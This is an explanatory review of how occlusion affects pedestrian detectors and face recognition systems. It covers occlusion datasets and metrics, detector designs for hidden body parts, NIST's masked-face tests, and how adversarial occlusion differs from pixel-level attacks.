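# Occlusion as a threat model for pedestrian detection and face recognition, and how occlusion attacks differ from pixel-level attacks

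## What is occlusion, and when does it count as a threat?

In computer vision, occlusion occurs when something in front of an object, called the occluder, hides part of that object from a sensor. For example, a parked car can hide a pedestrian's legs and hips, leaving only the head and shoulders visible to an approaching vehicle's camera. A surgical mask hides a traveller's nose, mouth and chin from the camera at a border gate. In both cases, software must make a decision about the person from the part that remains visible. If it is wrong, the vehicle may fail to brake, or the gate may stay shut.

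Most occlusion is unintentional. Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022), in *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*, list the usual occluders of pedestrians: fixed objects, moving objects, other people in a crowd, and the pedestrian's own body, as when an arm crosses the chest. They also cite an analysis of the Caltech Pedestrian dataset, a collection of annotated street images, in which the lower body tended to be hidden and the upper body visible. But a person who wants to get past a camera can deliberately hide the same information, and can go further by printing on the occluder a pattern computed to mislead the software. The attacker's gain depends on what the software does with the image.

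### Finding a person, recognising a face

A pedestrian detector takes an image and returns rectangles, called bounding boxes, around the people it detects, each with a confidence score. The system keeps only the boxes above a chosen confidence. To measure performance, testers compare the remaining boxes with ones drawn by human annotators, and count a pedestrian as found if one of the detector's boxes overlaps the annotators' box closely enough. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find. If a test set contains 200 pedestrians and the detector finds 170, the miss rate is 15%.

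Occlusion typically causes missed detections by lowering the detector's confidence score. As less of the body is visible, the score drops until it falls below the detection threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate, but the detector then also reports people who are not there, which can make a car brake hard and endanger the car behind. A miss rate therefore means little without the number of false alarms allowed in the test. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) covers seven detectors at occlusion levels from 0 to 99%, and detection worsened as less of the pedestrian was visible.

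Face recognition also begins with detection, because the software must first find the face. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the steps that follow. The software crops the face and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network converts the square into a list of numbers called a template. The software then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. Two photos of one face are never identical, because light, expression and head position vary, so the system declares a match when the score exceeds a threshold set by its owner. The score is not a probability, and each developer uses a different scale.

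Face recognition systems use such a comparison in two ways. In one-to-one verification, the system checks a face against a single stored photo, as a phone or a passport gate does. In one-to-many identification, it searches a gallery of stored templates for the faces most like the one in the new photo. Some search systems return only candidates above a similarity threshold. Criminal investigators usually search without a threshold and receive a ranked list, which a human must then review.

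Verification can make two kinds of error. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the system wrongly rejects, and the false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly accepts. Moving the threshold to lower one rate can raise the other. In an invented example, five pairs of photos of the same person score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66 and 0.52, and five pairs of photos of different people score 0.61, 0.45, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.12.

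- With the threshold at 0.50, the system accepts all five genuine pairs but also one wrong pair, the one at 0.61. The false non-match rate is 0% and the false match rate 20%.
- With the threshold at 0.70, it rejects every wrong pair, but it also turns away the genuine pairs at 0.66 and 0.52. The false match rate is now 0% and the false non-match rate 40%.

If the person whose pair scored 0.77 puts on a mask and the score falls to 0.55, the false non-match rate at the stricter threshold rises to 60%. The owner could lower the threshold back to 0.50 to admit everyone who belongs, masked or not, but that would also admit the wrong pair at 0.61 again. Occlusion can therefore reduce security as well as convenience, even when the masked person is honest.

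Real systems work with much smaller error rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of such software. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* suggests that a good setting for a phone would let a stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and reject the owner once in 100,000. That false match rate is too high for searching a large gallery, because a search made up of a million separate comparisons would return about a hundred wrong candidates. NIST's verification tests therefore use a much stricter default. In a recent round, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, an algorithm ranked slightly above the middle of a field of more than 350 had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 on border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million, meaning it rejected about one genuine pair in 93.

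A hand in front of the face or a pair of sunglasses lowers the similarity score, and the National Academies list occlusion among the causes of missed matches. They also warn that a low score may result from too little information in one photo rather than a difference between the two people. An operator therefore cannot tell a stranger from a customer in a scarf by the score alone. Sometimes the software finds no usable face and produces no score. Still, it can often identify a partly hidden face. When NIST's testers searched a gallery of 12 million police photographs for one of the Boston Marathon bombers, using a blurred picture with the chin hidden, all the algorithms returned the right man, and ten ranked him first.

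### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

In security research, a threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call these goals, knowledge and capabilities in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They treat the threat model as part of any defence, because without one, often no experiment could show that the defence had failed.

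The obvious goal of an attack on a pedestrian detector is to avoid being detected. Attacks on face recognition have two common goals, dodging and impersonation. In dodging, the attacker tries to avoid being recognised by causing a false non-match or a failed search. In impersonation, the attacker tries to be taken for a particular other person, which requires a false match. Any score below the threshold is enough for dodging, whereas impersonation requires a high score against one specific template. Simply covering the face can therefore work for dodging but is unlikely to work for impersonation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, treats attack success rates as meaningful only under a defined threat model and not as directly comparable between goals.

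Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its structure and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A black-box attacker knows neither, and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Many cases fall in between. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for assuming a white-box attacker. The first is an old rule of cryptography, that a defender should not count on keeping the design secret. The second is that a model which withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box ones, while the reverse does not hold. A black-box attacker can still train a substitute model, work out an attack on it, and then try that attack on the real target.

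Occlusion differs most from other attacks in what the attacker is able to do. Some attackers can edit the image file before the model receives it, while others can only change the scene in front of the camera by wearing or placing something. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) lists what a physical attack must survive: changes in lighting and viewpoint, limited camera resolution, printing errors and other noise. The object should also not attract attention. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) notes that stickers on a stop sign would pass for vandalism, while a poster over the whole sign would look highly suspicious.

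A complete threat model might specify that the attacker wants to walk past a surveillance camera undetected, has a copy of the camera's detector, and may wear a printed shirt but cannot touch the camera or its software. Changing any of these conditions changes what is being tested.

People try to fool face recognition in practice, often by crude means that don't require a computed pattern. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to the vocabulary of attacks, that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, while others used deepfakes or pictures and videos of somebody else. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service in a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

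### A van has no intentions

A parked van can hide a child from a pedestrian detector as completely as any attacker could, but without intent. Safety engineers would call it a hazard. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines hazards as conditions that can result in a system doing harm, and assesses risk by the probability and severity of that harm. "Threat" is a narrower term from security, although Khlaaf allows that in practice a threat can lead to a hazard or count as one. The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2, summarised in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), similarly classes resistance to attacks as security and resistance to natural disturbances as safety. Usage in machine learning is looser, and *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) notes that researchers often use "safety"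 for resistance to attackers as well.

Testing methods carry over more easily than the vocabulary. A tester can place a simulated van at random many times and count the failures, or can move it as an attacker would until the detector misses the pedestrian. Carlini and colleagues explain that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search may find it. If a strong search finds nothing, that is good evidence that chance will not produce a failure either, at least within the range of disturbances searched.

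Such a search may find a position of the van in which the detector fails, but it cannot show how often vans stand there, which a risk assessment also needs. That frequency matters less against an attacker, who will seek out the bad position. Khlaaf has a separate reservation about using threat modelling for safety, because threat modelling aims to protect a system from its surroundings, whereas safety is about protecting the surroundings from the system. The term "threat model" is therefore borrowed when it is applied to parked vans. Here it means a description of which occlusions a test includes (how large, where, in front of whom), and it does not require an adversary.

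Khlaaf proposes starting from the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, and looking for hazards within it and at its edges. For a car that drives in towns, those conditions include streets lined with parked vehicles.

### Four kinds of occlusion

Tests and attacks differ in who decides where the occluder goes and what it looks like. The table separates four kinds.

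| Kind | Who chooses the place | Who chooses the content | Effect on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural occlusion | Nobody with intent to deceive | Nobody with intent to deceive; the occluder looks as it happens to look | Removes it |
| Random occlusion | Chance, in a test | The tester, who deletes data or uses a simple fill such as grey | Removes it |
| Plain occluder at a chosen place | The attacker, or a tester acting as one | No one optimises it: a grey rectangle, an ordinary mask | Removes it |
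| Adversarial patch | The attacker, within the limits of the object | The attacker, who optimises a pattern against a model | Removes some and adds misleading information |

The last two rows make up adversarial occlusion, in which someone chooses the place, shape or content of the occluder to make the model fail. Authors do not always mean the same row by "occlusion", and a model that withstands the attacks in one row might still fail against those in another. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, study models that classify point clouds, the sets of points in space that a sensor such as lidar measures. Their attacker deletes selected points and adds none, so this attack belongs in the third row. The attacker of Wu and colleagues places a small rectangle on a photograph and chooses both its position and its pattern, so that attack belongs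 in the fourth.

The cases in the first and third rows can look identical on camera. For example, a commuter may wear a mask to avoid infection, and a fraudster may wear the same kind of mask to avoid recognition. The fraudster's mask is a threat because of the intent behind it, and that intent also means the fraudster may try again with a larger mask if the first one fails.

The distinction in the table's last column is also less clear than it looks, because every real occluder adds its own colours and edges to the image, and these can mislead a model by accident. The National Academies mention that similar thick-framed glasses on two different people can cause a false match, though less commonly in recent algorithms. The table separates the two cases by design, since the maker of an adversarial patch repeatedly adjusts its pattern to push the model towards an error, while nobody tuned those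 glasses to the model.

Unlike all four, a pixel-level attack hides nothing. The attacker changes the values of many or all pixels in the image, usually by too little for a person to notice, and computes the changes so that together they mislead the model. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, some models had been trained against attacks that could alter every pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The researchers then superimposed eyeglass frames on digital photos of faces. The frames covered 6.5% of the pixels, but the attacker could choose any pattern inside them. Carlini and colleagues point out that pixel-level attacks also commonly assume the attacker can write directly to the image that the model receives. An attacker wearing glasses only needs to stand in front of the camera.

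## How has occlusion been studied in pedestrian detection, and how much does it hurt?

To measure how much natural occlusion hurts a pedestrian detector, researchers need street images labelled with how much of each person is hidden. Much of the work uses two such datasets. The Caltech Pedestrian dataset comes from about ten hours of video filmed from a car in ordinary traffic around Los Angeles. CityPersons, published in 2017, consists of 5,000 still images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Both include a measure of occlusion for every pedestrian, and the details of that measure affect every result below.

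### Measuring how much of a person is hidden

*Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, describes how annotators labelled the Caltech video. They drew two boxes around each partly hidden pedestrian. The full box covers the whole body, including hidden parts the annotator had to estimate, and the visible box covers only what shows. The visibility ratio is the area of the visible box divided by the area of the full box, and the occluded fraction is one minus that ratio.

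Suppose a pedestrian's full box is 100 pixels high and 41 wide, which are typical proportions in Caltech. If a low wall hides the bottom 30 pixels, the visibility ratio is 0.7 and the occluded fraction is 30%. If a parked car hides the bottom 50, the visibility ratio is 0.5 and the occluded fraction is 50%. Dollár and colleagues call an occluded fraction of 1 to 35% partial occlusion and one of 35 to 80% heavy occlusion, so the wall causes partial occlusion and the car causes heavy occlusion. They found that above 80%, the person is typically hidden altogether.

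Rectangles capture the visible part of a body only crudely. If a lamp post covers someone's chest but leaves an arm showing on each side, the visible box is as large as the full box, so the boxes show no occlusion. Diagonal occluders cause similar problems. In 11% of the occluded cases in Caltech, no rectangle could represent the visible region.

*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) had a better starting point because its images came with each person's outline already traced. Annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software built a full-body box of fixed proportions around that line. The visible box is the tightest rectangle around the traced outline. The paper defines the "occlusion ratio" as the visible box's area divided by the full-body box's area, so a value near 1 means that almost nothing is hidden. Elsewhere, it uses the term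 in the ordinary sense, with higher values for more heavily occluded people.

The fixed proportions can also lower the visibility ratio of a person who isn't occluded. A slim person seen from the side might be 30 pixels wide inside a full box 41 pixels wide. The visibility ratio is then about 0.73, as if more than a quarter of the body were hidden.

### How often pedestrians are hidden on real roads

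Of the roughly 2,300 people in the Caltech video, 29% were never occluded while in view, 53% were occluded some of the time and 19% all of the time. About 70% were therefore at least partly hidden at some point, but Zhang and colleagues put the share of fully visible pedestrians in Caltech above 60%. The two figures are compatible because the first counts people over their whole time on camera and the second counts appearances in single frames. Counted by frame, about 126,000 of the dataset's 350,000 full-body boxes, or 36%, belong to someone who is occluded.

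When pedestrians in Caltech were occluded, the occlusion was usually severe. It was partial in only 10% of occluded cases, heavy in 35%, and more or less complete in 44%. Dollár and colleagues divided the full box into three columns and six rows and sorted the occlusions by which block of cells stayed visible. Seven of the 126 possible types covered nearly 97% of all cases. Occluders almost always hid pedestrians from below or from the side, and they hid the feet most often, probably because most occluders stand on the ground. Dollár and colleagues also mention a less likely explanation, that annotators fail to notice people when only their feet show.

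CityPersons is more crowded than Caltech, with about seven people per image against roughly one, and some images show around a hundred. Fewer than 30% of its pedestrians are fully visible. The side effect of the fixed box proportions may account for part of the difference from Caltech, but not for the crowds, which are visible in the images themselves.

Neither dataset shows how often an average car encounters hidden pedestrians, because the Caltech team chose neighbourhoods with many people on foot and the CityPersons images come from the centres of populous cities. The rate could be much lower on an ordinary suburban road.

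### From a detector's boxes to one number

The standard summary of a detector's misses and false alarms, the log-average miss rate, takes four steps to compute.

1. The evaluation software compares the detector's boxes with the annotators' full boxes, starting with the most confident. Two boxes match if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Each person can have only one match. Any box left over is a false alarm, and any person left over is a miss.
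2. The software repeats the count at many confidence thresholds. Each threshold yields a miss rate and a number of false alarms per image, and together they form a curve.
3. It reads the miss rate off the curve at nine points, from one false alarm per hundred images up to one per image. The points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which explains the "log" in the name: 0.01, 0.018, 0.032, 0.056, 0.1 and so on up to 1.
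4. It averages the nine miss rates.

If a detector's miss rates at the nine points are 62, 58, 54, 51, 48, 45, 42, 39 and 36%, their arithmetic and geometric means are both about 48%. The miss rate at the middle point, one false alarm per ten images, is also 48%. Dollár and colleagues note that the log-average miss rate is usually close to the miss rate at that point. A log-average miss rate of 48% therefore means, roughly, that a detector tuned to raise one false alarm per ten images misses about half of the pedestrians.

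The matching rule penalizes detections of occluded people because it always uses the full box, even if most of it lies behind a car. If a detector draws a box tightly around the visible upper half of a pedestrian, that box covers exactly half of the full box, which is not enough for a match. The software then records a miss and a false alarm, although the detection would have been enough to alert a car to the pedestrian. To score well, a detector has to estimate where the hidden legs end. Some of the reported harm from occlusion may therefore come from errors in estimating the size of people the detector did find.

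In 2012 Dollár and colleagues ran sixteen detectors on the Caltech dataset. For pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall, the best one had a log-average miss rate of 48% without occlusion, 73% under partial occlusion and 93% under heavy occlusion. Detectors that modelled the body as a set of parts got worse as steeply as those that treated it as a whole, although one might expect them to cope better with a missing part.

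After seeing these results, they proposed a test setting called "reasonable", which keeps only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and either unoccluded or partially occluded. The software ignores everyone else, so detecting or missing them doesn't affect the score. Researchers usually report the "reasonable" result, but it reveals very little about occlusion. The best detector of 2012 had a miss rate of 51% on it, only three points worse than on fully visible people, because partly hidden pedestrians are such a small share of the group. Five years later, Zhang and colleagues adapted the general object detector Faster R-CNN and trained it on Caltech. Its miss rate was 10.3% on the reasonable setting and 68.3% under heavy occlusion. Every miss also counts the same, however close the person is to the car, and some researchers have proposed weighting misses by danger instead.

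More varied training data helped most under heavy occlusion. When Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on CityPersons first and then on Caltech, the miss rate on the reasonable subset fell by about one point, to 9.2%. Under heavy occlusion it fell further, but was still 57.7%. That figure comes from the paper's table and would mean a gain of more than ten points, although the text puts the gain at about nine. The researchers attribute the gain to the larger number of occluded people in CityPersons.

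### Training detectors for missing body parts

In Caltech, a few occlusion patterns cover almost all cases, which suggested training a separate classifier for each. In *Handling Occlusions with Franken-classifiers* (2013), Mathias, Benenson and colleagues found a way to do this with little computation. They started with a detector that adds up the votes of 2,000 small decision rules, each of which uses up to three rectangles of the image. Discarding every rule that uses a hidden area would adapt the detector to a partly hidden person, but it would remove more than half of the rules when only 20% of the body is hidden, because many rules compare the head region with the feet region.

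Training a classifier from scratch for the whole body and for each of sixteen levels of occlusion from below gave the best results but took about 18 hours. Mathias and colleagues got nearly the same quality by reusing classifiers they had already trained.

They first trained a whole-body classifier, choosing rules that used the upper half of the box whenever several candidates had almost equal error rates. They then removed the rules that touched the lowest strip of the body and trained new ones until the classifier had 2,000 rules again. They repeated this with the resulting classifier for the next strip up, and continued until only the upper half of the body was left. The whole set of classifiers took about an hour and a half to train, 8% of the original time, and kept 97% of the quality.

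That 97% comes from a test that was easier than detecting pedestrians on real streets. Mathias and colleagues had too few real occluded pedestrians, so they used fully visible ones and had each classifier ignore the part that was supposed to be hidden. Each classifier was therefore matched exactly to the occlusion, and no car door or other object added misleading edges. For real images, the team ran 33 classifiers over the whole picture (one for the full body, sixteen for occlusion from below and eight for each side) and merged the results, giving less weight to classifiers that used less of the body.

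On the partly occluded pedestrians of Caltech, this lowered the log-average miss rate from 70.66% to 68.00%. The gain is small and based on little data. The standard Caltech test has 4,024 frames, according to *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), but Mathias and colleagues counted only 100 partly occluded pedestrians in the dataset. Each person therefore accounts for one percentage point, so the improvement amounts to detecting two or three more people. The miss rate also fell by about three points on two other datasets, which makes the improvement more convincing.

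Neural networks made it possible to put the same idea inside a single detector. In *Improving Occlusion and Hard Negative Handling for Single-Stage Pedestrian Detectors*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2018) used networks that predict all boxes and scores in one pass. To make up for the low scores of occluded people, they had each network also predict a grid of part scores, with six rows and three columns, for every candidate box. In training, a cell's correct value was 1 if the visible part of the pedestrian filled more than 40% of it, and 0 otherwise. For someone hidden from the waist down, the network should learn to output high values in the top three rows and low values below.

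Noh and colleagues tried two ways of turning the grid into one part score. The simpler one takes the highest cell value. The other learns 45 weightings of the cells, which can reflect common patterns such as "upper half visible", and feeds the results to a small additional network. The detector then multiplies the part score by its original confidence and takes the square root. If the original confidence was 0.30 and the part score is 0.90, the new score is √(0.30 × 0.90), or about 0.52. With a threshold of 0.50, the detector now finds a pedestrian it would have missed using the original confidence alone.

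A tree trunk that resembles a torso could get the same boost, so Noh and colleagues added a second correction to suppress such false alarms. It averages evidence from several layers of the network over the whole box. They report that their changes improved all four existing detectors they tested, with the best published results at the time in some heavy-occlusion settings.

The part scores correct the final score without changing the network's internal image features. *Mask Guided Attention Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2019) instead adjusts the features before scoring. Its network, MGAN, learns to map the visible parts of the body, then uses that map to strengthen features from those parts and weaken features from the occluder.

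### When the occluder is another person

A parked car and a crowd can hide the same fraction of a pedestrian's body but cause different errors. The car hides parts the detector uses, so the detector's confidence score drops. Another pedestrian does this too, but also adds another head and pair of shoulders nearby, so the detector also has to match each part to the right person.

The step that removes duplicate detections makes this worse. A detector usually produces many overlapping boxes for each person, and a final step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it too much. In a crowd, a deleted box may belong to someone else. Suppose the step deletes any box whose shared area with a more confident one exceeds half of the total area they cover. If two people have boxes of equal size, offset sideways by less than a third of a box's width,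 they will be detected as one person even if the network found both. Raising the limit would keep the second person's box but leave more duplicates around everyone else.

Such overlaps are common. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Repulsion Loss*, counted 3,157 pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images. For 48.8% of them, the overlap with another pedestrian's box was more than a tenth of the area the two boxes covered together, and for 26.4% it was more than three tenths.

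Wang and colleagues changed the loss, which is the penalty the network receives during training. An ordinary loss for boxes grows as the predicted box moves away from the correct one. Theirs adds a second term that grows as the predicted box gets closer to a neighbouring person. This discourages boxes from drifting halfway towards a neighbour, where they fit neither person well and are more likely to be removed in the deletion step. The second term addresses confusion between people, so there is little reason to expect it to help with someone standing behind a van, where there is no neighbouring box to avoid.

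The Caltech benchmark hardly tests pedestrian detection in crowds. Its annotators drew one box around each group of people they could not tell apart, and the evaluation ignores those groups. A good score on Caltech is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work well at a busy crossing.

### Which hidden parts go with missed pedestrians

An occluded fraction of 40% can mean that a pedestrian's legs are hidden or that the head and chest are. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined occlusion at individual points on the body, using images from 31 European cities with 194,909 pedestrians taller than 60 pixels. Annotators had marked the positions of 17 points on each pedestrian, such as ankles, elbows and ears, and whether each one was hidden. The researchers ran eight detectors and, for each point, subtracted the miss rate for pedestrians whose point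 was visible from the miss rate for those whose point was hidden.

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate averaged over all eight detectors was 21.1 percentage points higher when points on the lower body (hips, knees and ankles) were hidden. The difference was 12.2 percentage points for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for eyes, ears and nose. The table gives each detector's overall miss rate and the increase in percentage points for one body point from each region and for the hip.

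| Detector | Overall miss rate | Left ankle hidden | Left hip hidden | Left elbow hidden | Left ear hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | +6.4 | +5.7 | +4.3 | +2.4 |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | +11.7 | +10.6 | +8.2 | +4.3 |
| YOLOv12-X | 18.9% | +32.9 | +25.5 | +16.2 | +5.1 |
| YOLOv12-S | 19.8% | +32.7 | +25.8 | +16.8 | +5.5 |
| YOLOv12-S, further trained on CityPersons | 22.9% | +20.9 | +16.4 | +12.3 | +6.0 |
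| CSP | 25.1% | +16.8 | +15.1 | +12.2 | +6.9 |
| ALFNet | 34.1% | +28.7 | +21.0 | +15.6 | +6.6 |
| MGAN | 41.9% | +31.8 | +23.2 | +16.7 | +5.6 |

The two unmodified YOLOv12 models are general-purpose object detectors, while the others were trained on CityPersons. The order of the body regions is the same for every detector, so it is probably not a quirk of one design. The order also held when Khoshkdahan and colleagues kept only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, so small, distant figures do not explain it. This is a problem for drivers because the lower body is also what parked cars and low walls hide most often.

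The small figure for the head is weak evidence of what would happen to a pedestrian whose whole head is behind a road sign. The study compared different pedestrians as they happened to appear, without covering any part of them, and it counted a point as hidden even when the person's own body was in the way. Someone walking away from the camera therefore has hidden eyes and a hidden nose, even though the back of the head is in plain view, and the detectors found people seen from behind more reliably than people facing the camera.

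A van that hides a pedestrian's ankles often hides the knees as well, so the 21.1-point difference doesn't measure the effect of hiding one joint alone. To separate the effect of which part of the body is hidden from the effect of how much is hidden, a tester would have to cover equal areas of the same pedestrians at different heights.

The overall miss rates are also hard to compare across detectors, because a score of 0.25 does not mean the same thing for each one, and the study does not report how many false alarms each detector raised at that threshold. Cascade R-CNN's 5.6% may be partly due to a general tendency to give high scores. The YOLOv12-S rows show how the threshold can mislead. Further training on CityPersons narrowed the gap for a hidden ankle from 32.7 to 20.9 points, while the overall miss rate at this threshold rose by about three points. With no threshold, the same training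 lowered the overall miss rate from 5.9% to 3.4%.

Even with those reservations, the last row is sobering because MGAN, which was designed to focus on visible parts, had the highest overall miss rate of the eight and one of the largest gaps for hidden ankles. It was trained on CityPersons and tested on images from another dataset. Either its performance dropped in general on unfamiliar streets, or its ability to handle occlusion did not transfer well, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

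### A current detector, and a way to notice occlusion

*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, November 2026) reported how YOLOv8x, a detector from the widely used YOLO family, copes with occlusion on KITTI, a dataset recorded on German roads. KITTI's annotators judged by eye whether each pedestrian was fully visible, partly occluded or largely occluded. In a test set of 709 pedestrians that the researchers had set aside themselves, the detector missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians, 10% of the partly occluded and 27% of the largely occluded.

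Some of the drop in miss rate from 93% in 2012 to 27% is surely progress, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier one is an average over strict limits on false alarms, measured on grainy video. The later one was reported without a false-alarm count and comes from different images with different occlusion categories. It is safer to compare results within the newer study, where the same detector on the same streets was about nine times as likely to miss a largely hidden pedestrian as a visible one.

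The team had first tried to build a better detector. They trained and evaluated 81 models, some on images with random occlusion. The best random-occlusion method raised average precision (a score from 0 to 1) by 0.04 on KITTI's hard cases, but a similar method made no real difference on CityPersons. Feeding the network depth estimates made detection worse, as did an attention mechanism for visible parts, although the team ran that only once.

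They then tried the more modest task of recognising when a detected person is occluded. A vehicle or robot with that information could slow down or leave more room. The method compares two estimates of the person's distance, both made from a single camera's image. The first is based on the height of the detector's box, since people are of similar height and look smaller when farther away. Occlusion barely affects this estimate because the box normally spans the whole body, including hidden parts. The second comes from a neural network that estimates the distance to every visible surface, from which the method takes the nearest surface inside the box. If a car is in front of the person, that surface is part of the car.

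In one KITTI image, the two distance estimates were 10.5 and 10.7 metres for a fully visible pedestrian, but 20.8 metres by height and 13.6 by nearest surface for an occluded one. The method turns this disagreement into a score by multiplying the nearest distance by the height of the box in pixels. For visible people the product stays about constant, because doubling the distance halves the height. An occluder shortens the nearest distance but doesn't change the height, so a low product signals occlusion. When one detected pedestrian is heavily occluded and another is fully visible, the score ranks them correctly about 91% of the time. The method needs no training or occlusion labels.

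The score did less well on the team's own recording from a low-mounted robot camera, where a version with a fixed cut-off was no better than flagging the smallest boxes. The team has not tried it in dense crowds, where the nearest surface in a box may belong to any of several people.

The KITTI-trained detector's average precision also fell from 0.88 to 0.45 on 350 street images from Lagos, while a model trained on the more varied CityPersons reached 0.74. The Lagos images have no occlusion labels, so it is unknown how much of the drop is due to occlusion. Still, the drop suggests that a miss rate of 27% on German roads is a poor predictor of the rate in another city.

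The method also needs a box to examine, and the detector produces none for the 27% of largely hidden pedestrians it misses. A car relying on the method therefore gets no warning about these people, whom occlusion puts in the most danger.

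## How has occlusion been studied in face recognition, and how much does it hurt?

A pedestrian detector needs only enough of a body in view to detect a person, whereas face recognition software has to tell people apart, and a mask or sunglasses hides some of the features in which they differ. For two decades, researchers studied this problem mostly on small collections of photographs. When travellers around the world began wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, NIST used millions of border photos to measure how masks affect face recognition.

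### Sunglasses and scarves in the laboratory

In 1998, Aleix Martinez and Robert Benavente photographed more than a hundred people at the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona, who wore sunglasses or a scarf in some of the pictures. These images form the AR face database, which became a standard test for recognition under occlusion. Gross (2005), in a survey of face databases, counts 116 people, while NIST's *Biometric Database* catalogue lists 126 people and over 4,000 colour images. Each person attended two sessions, two weeks apart, and posed under the same 13 conditions each time. By 2005, more than 200 research groups had obtained the images.

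The team kept the camera settings, lighting and distance the same for everyone, so if software recognised a person's bare face but failed when they wore a scarf, the scarf was the likely cause. These controls also make the photos easier to recognise than those from a border gate, where people turn their heads and sunlight comes in from behind.

Many methods of the time, of which principal component analysis (PCA) is the best known, described a face by a few dozen numbers, each computed from every pixel. A scarf changes the pixels in the lower half of the picture and so disturbs all the numbers. *Lophoscopic PCA* describes an alternative from that period, which compares the eyes, nose and mouth separately and combines the results. This helped one such system when about 20% of the face was hidden.

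### Treating the covered part as an error

Wright, Yang and colleagues, in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation* (2009), proposed a method that does not need to know in advance which part of the face is covered. It tries to rebuild the new photo from stored photos and assigns whatever doesn't fit to a separate error term:

y = Ax + e

Here y is the new photo, written as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each column of A is a stored photo of a known person, x holds one weight per stored photo, and e holds one error per pixel. Many combinations of x and e satisfy the equation, because any misfit can go into e. The method picks the combination that minimises

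‖x‖₁ + ‖e‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values. This sum favours sparse solutions, in which most entries are zero. It suits occlusion because the photo should need the pictures of only one person, and the errors should be confined to the covered pixels.

In an invented example with six pixels, person A's stored photo has the values 80, 20, 60, 30, 70, 40 and person B's has 30, 70, 20, 80, 40, 60. The new photo is 80, 20, 60, 30, 0, 0, because a black scarf covers the last two pixels. A's photo, at a weight of 1, matches the first four pixels exactly and leaves errors of −70 and −40 in the last two, a total of 110 ignoring signs. B's photo alone, at its best weight, leaves a total error of about 161, spread over five pixels, so the method chooses A. A method that minimised squared errors would give the scarf's errors much more weight, since one error of 40 would count as much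 as 1,600 errors of 1.

With real photos, stored pictures of several people usually receive weight. The method therefore subtracts the estimated error from the new photo, tries to rebuild the remainder from each person's weighted pictures alone, and chooses the person whose pictures give the closest match.

The method depends on the error being sparse, a condition that sunglasses meet better than a mask that covers most of the face. It also assumes that the eyes in the new photo fall on the same pixels as the eyes in the stored ones, because a shift of a few pixels would create errors all over the face. Wright and colleagues worked with frontal views.

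### Losing the face before the comparison

Modern neural networks tolerate small shifts better, but they still rely on the face being in a standard position. After detecting a face, the software typically locates landmarks such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales the picture to bring them into that position. A mask hides the nose and mouth, so the software has to estimate where those landmarks are, and a bad estimate tilts or stretches the visible part of the face.

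Occlusion can therefore prevent the camera from capturing a usable picture, prevent the detector from finding a face in it, or cause errors in alignment. In the 2020 Biometric Technology Rally, a US test of complete systems, the camera failed to acquire an image in 6% of attempts on bare faces and 14% on masked ones, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*. The algorithm found no face in another 1% of masked cases. A better comparison method would not have prevented these failures, because about 15 of every 100 masked attempts failed before the software compared any faces.

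### NIST's tests with digital masks

NIST published two reports on masks in 2020, both by Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, published in July, covered 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before mid-March 2020, without expecting a test on masked faces. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, published in November, added 65 newer algorithms and removed some expired ones, bringing the total to 152.

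Both tests used about 6.2 million photos. Roughly a million were portraits from applications for immigration benefits, taken in an office against a white background. The other 5.2 million were webcam photos of travellers entering the United States, often with the head tilted or the face underexposed. The researchers used software to find facial landmarks in the border photos and draw a single-colour mask over each face. They then compared each masked photo with the same person's unmasked application portrait, as a border gate would compare a masked traveller with a passport or visa photo. They ran 200 million comparisons between different people to set each algorithm's threshold.

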